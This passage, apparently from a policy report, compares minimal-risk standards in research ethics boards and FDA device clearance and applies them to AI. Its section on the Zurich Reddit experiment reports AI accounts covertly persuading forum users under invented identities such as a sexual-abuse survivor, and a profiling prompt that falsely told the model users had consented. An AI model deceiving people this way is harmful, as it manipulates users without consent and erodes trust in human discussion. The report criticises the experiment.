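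Rid and colleagues tried the method on two procedures in adults, an allergy skin test and a liver biopsy in which a doctor takes tissue through a needle. They graded the evidence for each estimate, and counted expert opinion or data from fewer than 100 observations as weak. They compared the procedures mainly with driving and sport, because good data exist on those risks and they seem acceptable even when a person gains nothing, as in a charity basketball game. The table gives some of their estimates per 100,000 people.

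| Severity | Everyday comparator | Allergy skin test | Liver biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Bruise: about 100,000 | Brief pain: about 100,000 | Brief pain: about 100,000 |
| Small | Common cold: about 22,000 | Mild allergic reaction: 11 to 30 | Anxiety: 31,000 |
| Moderate | Fracture or dislocation in a surfing contest: about 70 | Moderate or severe reaction: 2 to 5 | Bleeding that needs a transfusion: 160 to 733 |
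| Significant | Torn knee ligament at sports practice: about 8 | (included above) | Perforated gallbladder: 12 to 22 |
| Major | Loss of a finger in a day of service work: about 0.008 | none listed | none listed |
| Severe | Paraplegia from a day's skiing: about 0.03 | none listed | none listed |
| Catastrophic | Death on a riskier car trip: about 0.2 | Death: about 0 (one reported case) | Death: 0 to 40 |

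The allergy test passes, which suggests that the 70 per cent of chairs who rated it above minimal risk were too cautious, unless it is worse for children than for adults. The biopsy clearly fails, since its risk of death may be up to 200 times that of the car trip. The drug study from the 2002 survey would also fail, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 is five times the 0.2 per 100,000 in the table. Wendler co-authored both papers, and the later one supports the 89 per cent of chairs who rated that study above minimal risk.

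The limits in the lower half of the table oddly permit a higher chance of death than of paraplegia, and a higher chance of paraplegia than of losing a finger. A committee that applied step 4 literally would accept a procedure with a 0.1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone and reject one with the same chance of causing the loss of a finger. Because the comparators come from different activities, a procedure that just met the limit at every level would combine the risks of a surfing contest, a day's skiing and a dangerous drive, and few people do all three in one day.

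Rid and colleagues chose these activities only to illustrate the method, and a committee could choose better ones. But the method gives no criteria for deciding which comparators are acceptable, so the committee would have to use its judgement. It would also need judgement to assign a harm to a level, or to decide whether a 25 in 100,000 chance of a fracture is effectively the same as a 20 in 100,000 chance. Rid and colleagues acknowledge all this. A sceptic could fairly reply that the decision is still largely intuitive and that the numbers make it look more exact than it is. On this view, a board should discuss the figures as evidence without being bound by the result.

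Relying on intuition alone is worse, though. *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?* points out that nobody could then explain why one judgement is correct, or show that a decision was made for good reasons and not corrupt ones. If two boards use the four steps and disagree about MRI, they can at least find out whether they differ over how often children panic in the scanner, which more data could settle, or over how bad the panic is.

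The method would be much harder to use on a chatbot update. The scale covers insomnia, major depression and psychosis, which are relevant harms, but it gives no examples of social or economic harm because these depend heavily on context. Step 3 is the bigger obstacle, because doctors have published data on allergy tests and biopsies for decades, but nobody has data on an update that users have not yet received. Most of the estimates would therefore count as weak evidence. Rid and colleagues also wanted specialist committees to rate each common procedure once, so that thousands of local boards need not repeat the work in meetings that may allow as little as eight minutes for a new study. That saves effort when the same procedure comes up repeatedly, but a chatbot may change before anyone has finished rating it.

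### Later evidence from boards

Researchers have continued to find inconsistency, though few have measured it as directly as Shah and colleagues did. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found that 61 of the papers it covered (31 per cent) examined variation between ethics boards. Several reported that boards interpret the same guidelines differently. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the US rules, according to Levine and colleagues, leave each board to decide what level of risk is acceptable, in keeping with the National Commission's preference for local control.

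*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes from three exercises in England that tested real boards by giving several of them the same study.

| Study under review | Boards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional opinions, 6 rejections |
| Sleep boxes for newborns who share a bed with a parent | 20 | 15 provisional opinions, 5 rejections |
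| Two ways of managing blood transfusions in premature babies | 12 | 9 approvals, 3 rejections |

The boards differed even more in their reasons. Trace and Kolstoe calculated the share of each board's issues that more than half of the boards raised. The average was 23 per cent for the herbal medicine study, 35 per cent for the sleep boxes and 32 per cent for the transfusion trial. In the first two exercises the boards could not question the researchers, which may have left them with worries that a short conversation would have settled. The third was more realistic, because the boards could question the researchers and did not know they were in an experiment.

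These boards were judging whole studies, so the results are only indirect evidence about the minimal-risk test. The three boards that rejected the transfusion trial thought it was unethical to enroll babies by default and leave parents to opt out, so better data on risk would not have changed their minds.

Boards can also agree. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* followed one standard protocol through 14 US hospitals, and all 14 obtained approval without revising it. One hospital accepted another board's decision, so there were 13 independent reviews. The study concerned improvements in hospital care, and boards may agree more easily on such research than on procedures involving needles or scanners.

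*Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* found "fundamental disagreements" among board experts even about the risks of research that uses only existing records, which is closer to much work on AI. One expert said that a study using sensitive, identifiable data might exceed minimal risk at "some conservative institutions" and count as minimal risk at others. Reviewers' backgrounds may partly explain the disagreements. In *Ranking Research Methodology by Risk*, a survey of ethics board members, one respondent had more experience with clinical trials than with other research and was aware that this affected their perception of risk.

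Regulators can reduce this variation by deciding common cases in advance. *Pediatric Magnetic Resonance Research and the Minimal-Risk Standard* concluded that an MRI scan is within minimal risk for children but that sedation and contrast agents, which make some tissues show up more clearly, are not. This is more useful than the survey result, in which 48 per cent of chairs rated MRI without sedation as minimal risk and 44 per cent rated it higher. Because MRI without sedation is also on the federal list for expedited review, the chairs who rated it higher would now have to record their reasons.

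Where no such list exists, developers who can choose their reviewer can exploit the inconsistency. Suppose a developer may consult three reviewers independently and use whichever answer it likes best. If each has a 48 per cent chance of finding minimal risk, as the chairs did for MRI, the chance that at least one will is 86 per cent. Even at the 23 per cent rate for the allergy test, it is 54 per cent. An AI rule that relied on outside reviewers would therefore need to assign them, or at least make developers disclose every opinion they had sought.

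### What the public accepts

Boards might apply the test more consistently if they knew what risks the public accepts. Schupmann, Li and Wendler surveyed 1,658 US adults on this in the summer of 2020 and published the results in *Pediatrics* in January 2022. HealthDay's *U.S. adults support net-risk pediatric research* (2021) reports that each person considered one of four procedures of increasing risk, used in three studies of increasing value to society. Of those surveyed, 84.5 per cent said it can be appropriate to expose children to research risks for the benefit of others, and 15.5 per cent said it never is. About 91 per cent approved of a blood draw and 69 per cent of a bone marrow biopsy, which is much more invasive.

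In Relias Media's *IRBs Determine Acceptable Risk for Pediatric Studies*, Wendler said he suspected that boards were mostly approving very low-risk studies and rejecting riskier ones, perhaps because they wrongly believed the public would object. He advised researchers to give boards data on a procedure's risks instead of asserting that the risks are minimal.

According to the American Academy of Pediatrics, about half of respondents supported research with more serious risks if it might help future patients live longer, but only a quarter would have enrolled their own child. These risks included a 1 in 100 chance of death for children who already had a short life expectancy. A developer that decides what risks its users may run is also deciding for other people, which is another reason to be wary of self-classification.

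The survey measured what people find acceptable, which is different from minimal risk. Support rose with the value of the research, especially for the riskier procedures, but value is not part of the definition of minimal risk.

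## US medical devices: lighter review by comparison with an earlier product

Ethics boards disagree partly because nobody knows exactly how dangerous daily life is. US law on medical devices avoids that problem by comparing new devices with earlier products. A manufacturer can avoid the most demanding review by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one that has already been sold. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed devices this way since 1976 and now clears most medical AI the same way.

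### How the comparison works

Before 1976, medical devices generally reached the US market without FDA review, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). Congress then divided them into three classes by risk. The examples in the table come from *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013).

| Class | Risk | Example | Usual review before sale |
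|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Toothbrush | Often none |
| II | Moderate | Infusion pump | Comparison with an earlier device |
| III | High | Metal-on-metal hip implant | Premarket approval, with clinical data |

The full safety review is called premarket approval. The lighter route is called the 510(k), after a section of the law, and the earlier device used for comparison is called the predicate. To clear a new device, the FDA must find that it has the same intended use as its predicate. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. Zargar and Carr (2018) point out in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* that this rarely requires independent clinical evidence. A new kind of device with no predicate can go through De Novo classification and then serve as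 a predicate itself.

The first predicates were devices sold before 28 May 1976, whose makers had never had to prove that the devices worked or were safe. The Institute of Medicine found that Congress meant the comparison to be a temporary measure while the FDA sorted existing products into classes. Instead, it became the normal route. Shapiro (2014) reports in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* that about 98 per cent of the devices that need premarket review go through it.

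A predicate need not still be on sale. Ardaugh and her co-authors note that even a device its maker has recalled can serve as a predicate, unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. According to *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), this includes devices under a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind.

### How small differences add up

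If each device in a chain closely resembles the one before it, the last can still be very different from the first. Let R be the risk of the original device, and suppose each new device is at most a fraction d riskier than its predicate. After n steps, the risk can be as high as

R × (1 + d)ⁿ.

With ten steps of at most 10 per cent each, the limit is about 2.6 times the original risk.

| Largest increase per step | After 7 steps | After 10 steps | After 52 steps |
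|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.07 times | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |
| 5% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 13 times |
| 10% | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 142 times |

The chains that Zargar and Carr traced for surgical meshes averaged seven steps, and weekly software updates would produce 52 steps in a year. The figures for accumulated risk are upper limits, because some changes may lower the risk. If five changes each raised the risk by 10 per cent and five each lowered it by 10 per cent, the final product would carry about 5 per cent less risk than the original.

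The law does not permit a 10 per cent increase in risk, since a new device must be as safe as its predicate, but a reviewer can object only to an increase that somebody can detect. Suppose 3 per cent of patients with an implant need another operation within five years. A standard trial would need about 53,000 patients in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 3.3 per cent. After ten successive increases of 10 per cent, the rate would be 7.8 per cent, and a trial comparing the latest device with the original would need only about 350 patients in each group. A regulator could therefore detect the cumulative increase with a fairly small trial by occasionally requiring a comparison with a fixed early product, even if testing every small change is impractical.

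### The ancestry of a hip implant

In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a DePuy hip implant with a metal ball and socket, without a clinical study. Ardaugh and her co-authors traced its ancestry back more than five decades, through 95 devices. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, explain that the implant combined three characteristics that DePuy had compared with different earlier devices. Comparing each characteristic separately does not test how they behave together. In use, the implant shed metal particles.

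By September 2008, Australia's joint registry was reporting that an unusually high proportion of patients with the implant needed repeat surgery. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 per cent needed it within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. Because the 2010 report included five-year results, some patients outside the United States must have received the implant by 2005, so a regulator that required clinical data in 2008 might have had some to examine.

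The ASR XL was one of several metal-on-metal hip designs. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that more than 500,000 US patients received such hips and that one design failed in nearly half of patients within six years.

This was a Class III device, which Congress had always intended for premarket approval. The law let such devices use the lighter route until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required approval. By December 2012 the FDA had not finished doing so, and 19 types of high-risk device could still be cleared by comparison. The case is therefore strong evidence against using the route for high-risk devices, but weaker evidence against using it for an infusion pump.

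Moderate-risk devices also have complicated ancestries. Zargar and Carr studied 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Of the 400 earlier devices in their ancestry, 97 per cent descended from six meshes sold before 1976. Of the 74 new meshes whose predicates are known, 12 descended from meshes that manufacturers had recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. The recalled meshes had been on sale for three to five years before the recalls, and one had 24 descendants.

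A device with a recalled ancestor has not necessarily inherited the flaw. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* covered 2,118 hip devices, of which 1.6 per cent were recalled for design problems. Of 51 recently approved devices, 32 (63 per cent) had a link to at least one of those recalled devices. But even if 1.6 per cent of devices were recalled at random, a device with 60 ancestors would have a 62 per cent chance of at least one such link.

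Recall rates are more informative. Medical Xpress (2023) described a study of more than 35,000 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, which found that devices citing three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were about 81 per cent more likely to be recalled than devices citing none. Devices with newer predicates were also recalled more often. This is only a correlation, but a plausible explanation is that faults in newer predicates have had less time to appear.

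### Whether to replace the route

The Institute of Medicine's committee concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) process lacked the legal basis to screen moderate-risk devices reliably for safety and effectiveness, and that the FDA could not turn it into a reliable screen. Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011) reported that the committee wanted a new framework that combined review before sale with better monitoring afterwards. FDAnews' *IOM* (2011) reported that the FDA and the industry disagreed with the committee. In 2023, the FDA proposed more modest improvements that left the legal standard unchanged, including draft guidance on choosing better predicates.

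Shapiro defends substantial equivalence as the right approach for most devices. The trial sizes above support this view, because a manufacturer that had to recruit tens of thousands of patients to test a slightly different screw would probably keep selling the old one, even if the new one were better. A smaller trial, with about 110 patients in each group, would have had an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing the ASR XL's 13 per cent failure rate from a 3 per cent rate, but it would have taken five years. Delaying every modest improvement that long would also harm patients.

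Most cleared devices are never recalled. Figures in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* imply an average recall probability of about 11 per cent, and recalls can be for label corrections as well as dangerous implants. The FDA's 1986 memorandum, *Premarket Notification Review Program*, warned that judging equivalence too narrowly would impose the burdens of premarket approval on devices that did not need it, and that judging it too broadly would let devices with new risks onto the market without adequate control.

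These are good reasons not to demand a trial for every change, but they don't justify letting the comparator keep changing indefinitely. A review that would be wasteful after each of ten changes may be well worth doing after all ten.

### AI devices and their predicates

The FDA had authorised about 1,600 AI-based devices by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 that the agency authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 used the 510(k) route and nine used De Novo. The median review took 151 days for 510(k) devices and 372 days for De Novo devices. The De Novo devices were less familiar, which partly explains the difference.

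The 510(k) devices cited 141 different main predicates, and 50 of these (35 per cent) did not use AI. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, had similarly found that more than a third of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 originated from non-AI devices in the first generation. They also found that the AI's task often changed along the chains of predicates, especially in radiology, and they considered this a safety concern.

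A non-AI predicate can be a reasonable comparison for some purposes. If a new device automates a measurement that doctors made manually in older software, the manufacturer can check whether the two methods give the same answer. But the new device may fail in ways the old one could not, such as by performing worse on patients who were rare in its training data. Outsiders often cannot check for this. Only 26 of the 168 public summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and only 49 reported both how often the device caught a condition and how often it correctly ruled one out.

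The predicates were also recent, with a median age of 2.2 years. The flawed meshes were on sale for longer than that before their recalls, so the FDA could clear several devices by comparison with a flawed AI device before anyone discovered the problem.

Three studies have counted recalls of AI devices: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), and *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025).

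| Study | AI devices | Recalls | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 devices (6.3%), 182 recall events | 43% of events came within a year of clearance |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 devices (4.8%) | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | 162 recall events | Software design caused 42% of events |

The overall rates are low, though many of these devices had not been on sale for long. The early recalls are more worrying, because the share of recalls that came in the first year was about double that for all 510(k) devices. Lee and colleagues suggest that the process may overlook early failures of AI.

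Clinical testing may make recalls less likely, but it is unclear by how much. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and colleagues found that the raw recall rate was three times as high without a clinical study, but the gap shrank once they adjusted for other differences between devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9 per cent chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the uncertainty around each estimate was much larger than the difference between them. Companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways.

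Low recall rates are also weaker evidence of safety for AI than for implants. A patient with a failing hip implant is in pain and returns to the surgeon. If software misses a tumour, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later, possibly without anyone connecting the delay with the software. Direct evidence of benefit is scarce as well. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reported that researchers had evaluated only three of more than 1,300 cleared AI devices for their effect on patient outcomes.

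### Change control plans

A developer may want to update an algorithm several times in the five months that a typical 510(k) review takes. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specified updates in advance, so the developer can make them without a new submission. The plan describes the changes, the tests that each new version must pass and the risks the changes might create. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new submission.

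Suppose a program that looks for nodules on lung scans misses 10 per cent of them. If each update could miss up to 10 per cent more nodules than the version before it, the program might miss 26 per cent after ten updates. A plan could instead require every version to miss no more than 10 per cent on a fixed test, so that each update is compared with the standard the FDA set rather than with the previous version. The 2022 law that established these plans also limits drift between products by allowing another device to use only the originally cleared version as its predicate, not a version changed under the plan.

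A fixed test also has weaknesses. If a developer uses the same scans repeatedly, its software may come to do well on those scans and worse on others, so somebody needs to keep the test data secret or refresh it. The plan protects patients only from harms that its tests can detect. Tests for missed nodules are easier to design than tests for the warmer chatbot, whose developer would have to decide in advance how to measure harm to users in crisis. Developers face the same choice between a fixed and a moving comparator when they compare a new general-purpose AI model with an older one.

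Few developers have used the option. Almarie and colleagues found change control plans in 28 of the 168 summaries from 2024, or 17 per cent. They suggest that manufacturers may be unsure how to use the plans, and note that some plans may be missing from the public summaries.

### What the FDA moved out of review in 2026

Some health software does not have to be compared with an earlier product at all. On 6 January 2026 the FDA widened this group by revising its guidance on software that advises doctors and on low-risk wellness products. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They thought it unusual to make such changes without asking for public comment.

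By law, software that advises doctors is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, including that the doctor can review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022 the FDA said the software must also offer a list of options. According to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), critics objected that this forced developers to invent alternatives even when clinical guidelines supported a single best treatment. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, provided only one is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. It also dropped its statement that software for time-critical decisions counts as a device. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* notes that the FDA had firmly defended some of its stricter positions only a year earlier.

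The law firm Honigman argues in *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* that the updates are not wholesale revisions, and the four criteria remain. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined how a developer should judge whether a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. In practice, developers classify their own software, since they can start selling it without asking the FDA if they think it qualifies.

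The wellness guidance relaxes oversight of some products that measure blood pressure or blood glucose, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The change mainly benefits wearables that take readings without piercing the skin. Whether a product qualifies depends heavily on its maker's claims. Synaptic Digest's *FDA Changed the Rules for Wellness Apps. Are You Still a Device?* explains that an alert can count as a wellness feature if it does not name a disease, call a reading abnormal, include clinical thresholds or provide ongoing monitoring to manage a disease.

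A rule based on claims is easy to apply, but it lets a developer escape review by changing the wording without changing the sensor. If a wristband misses dangerously high blood pressure, the reading is just as wrong whether or not the packaging mentions hypertension. The wording might still reduce the harm if it discourages people from adjusting their medicine based on the reading, but that depends on how people use the product, which the FDA cannot learn from the label. Marketing may also go further than the official claims. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the marketing of 119 devices with their clearance summaries and found clear discrepancies over AI capabilities in 12.6 per cent.

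For generative AI, which produces text or images, the FDA is considering a different way to sort devices by risk. Under the approach in its August discussion paper (FDA, 2026), the agency would consider how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. On such a scale, a program that drafts a routine letter for a doctor to check would rank low, and one that orders drugs on its own would rank high, regardless of their predicates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the general approach but asks for refinements.

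The FDA has also begun a pilot that lets manufacturers release generative AI devices to patients first and prove their safety later, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026). If these devices follow the pattern of earlier medical AI, many of their faults will appear in the first year of use, before the evidence of safety is complete.

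## The Zurich experiment on Reddit: AI persuasion judged to be low risk

A regulator can compare a new medical device with an earlier one. For an AI that tries to change people's opinions, the obvious comparison is the persuasion people already meet every day from advertisers, campaigners and strangers online. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich made this kind of comparison in April 2025 to defend an experiment in which AI had secretly argued with Reddit users.

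### What the researchers did

People on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments, but from November 2024 to March 2025 the researchers used AI accounts to reply to 1,061 posts, according to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the number of comments at 1,783.

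The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, language models received only the post. For a personalised reply, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 contributions. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For all three, the software wrote 16 candidate replies, a model picked the best, and an account posted it between ten minutes and three hours later. A team member checked every comment for harmful or unethical content.

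| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The AI replies earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. The personalised and generic replies did about equally well, so there is no good evidence that profiling people made the AI more persuasive. The rates are less certain than the intervals suggest, because the researchers excluded posts that had disappeared from the forum, leaving 478 of 1,061. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the true rates were lower. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticises the study for not controlling for deleted posts or for other bots. A delta also records someone's view at the end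 of a discussion, which may have changed a month later.

Some accounts invented identities, including a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, as reported in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, noted that the planned instructions ruled out lying about facts but allowed a made-up persona, so these identities were not simply model errors. The instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

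### What the ethics committee advised

A faculty ethics committee reviewed the experiment in April 2024, about seven months before it began. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers submitted it as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university says such advice isn't legally binding.

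The researchers did not follow the second and third recommendations. They told users nothing until they had finished collecting data, and they broke the forum's rule on AI comments. They nevertheless wrote in their draft that the ethics committee had approved the study.

According to the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), a public statement by the forum's moderators, the researchers also switched from the values-based arguments the committee had authorised to personalised ones without consulting it again. They had earlier referred to a provision that lets a group of studies go to the committee before the details of each one are settled. Such a provision saves reviewers from reading four similar applications, but it makes later changes hard to police, because nobody can tell whether a researcher has departed from a plan that was never specific. Under the US rule on changes to approved research,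 the team would have had to wait for a reviewer to approve the switch.

It is also unclear who was supposed to supervise the work. In April 2025 the university said it had formally warned the principal investigator. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only after leaving, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. Zurich's data protection commissioner, who was concerned about the profiling of users, had not opened a formal investigation by then, partly because she didn't know whether to investigate the university or individuals.

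The word "minimal" appears only in the response to the moderators' complaint, after the experiment was over. The moderators quote a statement that the project "yields important insights", that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal", and that suppressing publication would therefore be disproportionate. They attribute this statement first to the university and later to the researchers. It was an argument for publishing the results, and it did not exempt the study from review. The university said its committee had considered the study unusually difficult.

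The statement called the risks minimal without specifying a comparison, and little evidence supported it. The draft reports how often people changed their minds but includes no measure of distress. A survivor of sexual violence might have confided in an account with a similar but invented history, and the researchers' figures would have shown only whether the conversation earned a delta.

### The complaint and the defence

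The moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They wanted an apology, an internal review and stronger oversight, and they did not want the results published. They also argued that such experiments "impact communities, not just individuals". Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, made a similar point in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). She asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans and, if not, whether the forum could serve its purpose. A test that considers only the risk to each person would miss most of this harm, because reading one AI comment may not hurt anyone, while learning that any comment might be fake affects everyone who uses the forum.

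In their defence, the researchers said that the question was important, that nobody had tested AI persuasion in a real setting, and that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. The last claim resembles the practicability condition for waiving consent in US research. It has some force, because people who know they are in an experiment may argue differently. But researchers can study persuasion in other ways. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment with 955 survey participants in which AI arguments worked whether or not people recognised the AI as AI. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test its models' persuasiveness. Neither method shows exactly how an unsuspecting forum user would react, but the researchers could still have used such methods to study the question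 less realistically.

The defence soon failed. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing "formal legal demands". The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The ethics committee said it intended to adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

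### Does existing exposure make a study low risk?

Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the researchers called their work a "controlled, low-risk study." They argued that the capabilities they studied were already available to anyone, and that malicious actors could use them at scale to manipulate elections or incite hatred.

This argument claims both that the study gave no new power to people who want to manipulate others and that it did little to the people in it. The first claim is about marginal risk to the world, and it is plausible because the team used existing models. But it doesn't support the second, because a study can harm its participants even if it only does what others could already do.

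To defend the second claim, the researchers would need to show that users already encountered similar manipulation. Suppose, for illustration, that a regular reader sees 100 comments a week, ten of them from undisclosed bots. One more bot comment, from a research team, raises the reader's exposure to bots by a tenth. If that comment is no more harmful than the other ten, the additional risk is small. A reviewer should take this into account when judging the size of the risk.

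But the researchers' own results weaken it. If their AI was several times as persuasive as the humans on the forum, ordinary argument there did not expose readers to equivalent persuasion. The draft says the personalised replies were approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI. Persuasion is not harmful in itself, and people come to this forum to have their views challenged, but it becomes more dangerous when the argument rests on an invented life story that the reader cannot check. The researchers also could not have known the persuasion rate beforehand, because they were running the experiment to measure it.

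Facebook's earlier experiment on "emotional contagion" drew wide criticism in 2014. According to the World Health Organization's guidance *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), the company altered users' news feeds to elicit emotional reactions, for example to see whether fewer positive posts would lead people to express more sadness. The argument from existing exposure is stronger for Facebook's experiment than for the Zurich one, because the Zurich accounts added something the forum had explicitly banned. Facebook already chose which posts to show people, and every choice has some emotional effect, so its experiment replaced one selection with another.

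Yet the Facebook case also shows why the argument is dangerous. The company itself set how much manipulation of the feed was normal. If regulators had compared its experiments with users' everyday experience of Facebook, the more it manipulated the feed in its ordinary business, the more it could have done in an experiment without review.

The same thing can happen when no single company controls the baseline. Suppose a rule exempts any project that exposes people to no more covert AI persuasion than they already encounter, and a reader sees 99 human comments and one bot comment a week. The first exempt project can add one bot comment, making two, and the second can add two more, making four. After five projects at the limit, the reader sees 32 bot comments alongside the same 99 human ones, and every project has passed the test. Risk can build up similarly among medical devices when each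 new device is slightly riskier than its predicate. Here it can build up even if no project is more harmful per comment than the one before, because each project's comments become part of the baseline for the next.

A regulator could prevent this by setting a fixed baseline. The baseline could be the level of exposure on a particular date, but a better choice is a forum whose members follow its rules, much as the absolute standard for research on children refers to healthy children in safe surroundings. The rules of r/changemyview allow no undisclosed AI, so any experiment that used it there would need full review.

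A critic could object that this standard wrongly assumes a forum without bots. Several readers who commented on Retraction Watch's article thought Reddit was already full of them, and if they are right, a strict rule would hinder researchers while doing nothing about the bots. Research on manipulation may also help platforms defend themselves. But a study that loses its exemption isn't banned. A full review could still weigh its value, and the moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. Pursuit responds to the claim that others do it anyway by arguing that universities should set a higher standard.

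Even a perfect comparison of risks would leave out the wrong of deception. The US definition of minimal risk covers "harm or discomfort", but someone who never discovers a lie may suffer neither and still have lost the chance to decide whether to take part. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst describes taking part in a study as providing a service, which entitles people to know about the risks even when these are low. On this view, a low risk does not excuse researchers from telling participants about it.

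Deception can be acceptable in research. Misinformation researchers sometimes hide the exact purpose of a study and explain it afterwards, but their participants normally know they are in a study. Similarly, the US exemption for benign behavioural interventions covers deception about the nature or purpose of the research only if the subject agrees in advance to be deceived. An AI exemption could include the same condition, whatever baseline it used to judge risk.

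### What ethics boards are now told about AI

Guidance for ethics boards has not settled when an AI study counts as minimal risk. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) addresses the question most directly. The committee thought that AI research using identifiable data collected for other purposes would "probably" be minimal risk when it needed review at all, because data collection has become "a ubiquitous reality of everyday life". It also thought such research would very likely qualify for a waiver of consent.

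This reasoning lets industry practice raise the level of risk that counts as ordinary. Companies have made data collection ubiquitous, often without giving people a realistic way to refuse, and researchers may then treat it as an ordinary risk of life. SACHRP was describing how boards would probably read the current rules, but it warned that much AI research complies with those rules without necessarily protecting people adequately. It also expected most boards to leave out harms to groups, such as profiling and the reinforcement of bias. In an earlier version, which HHS published in July 2022, the committee observed that the rules do not address whether federally funded research should meet a higher standard than commercial activity. Its recommendations are advisory and do not represent government policy.

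The passage would not have settled the Zurich case anyway. It concerns existing data, but the Zurich team used people's data to intervene in their conversations.

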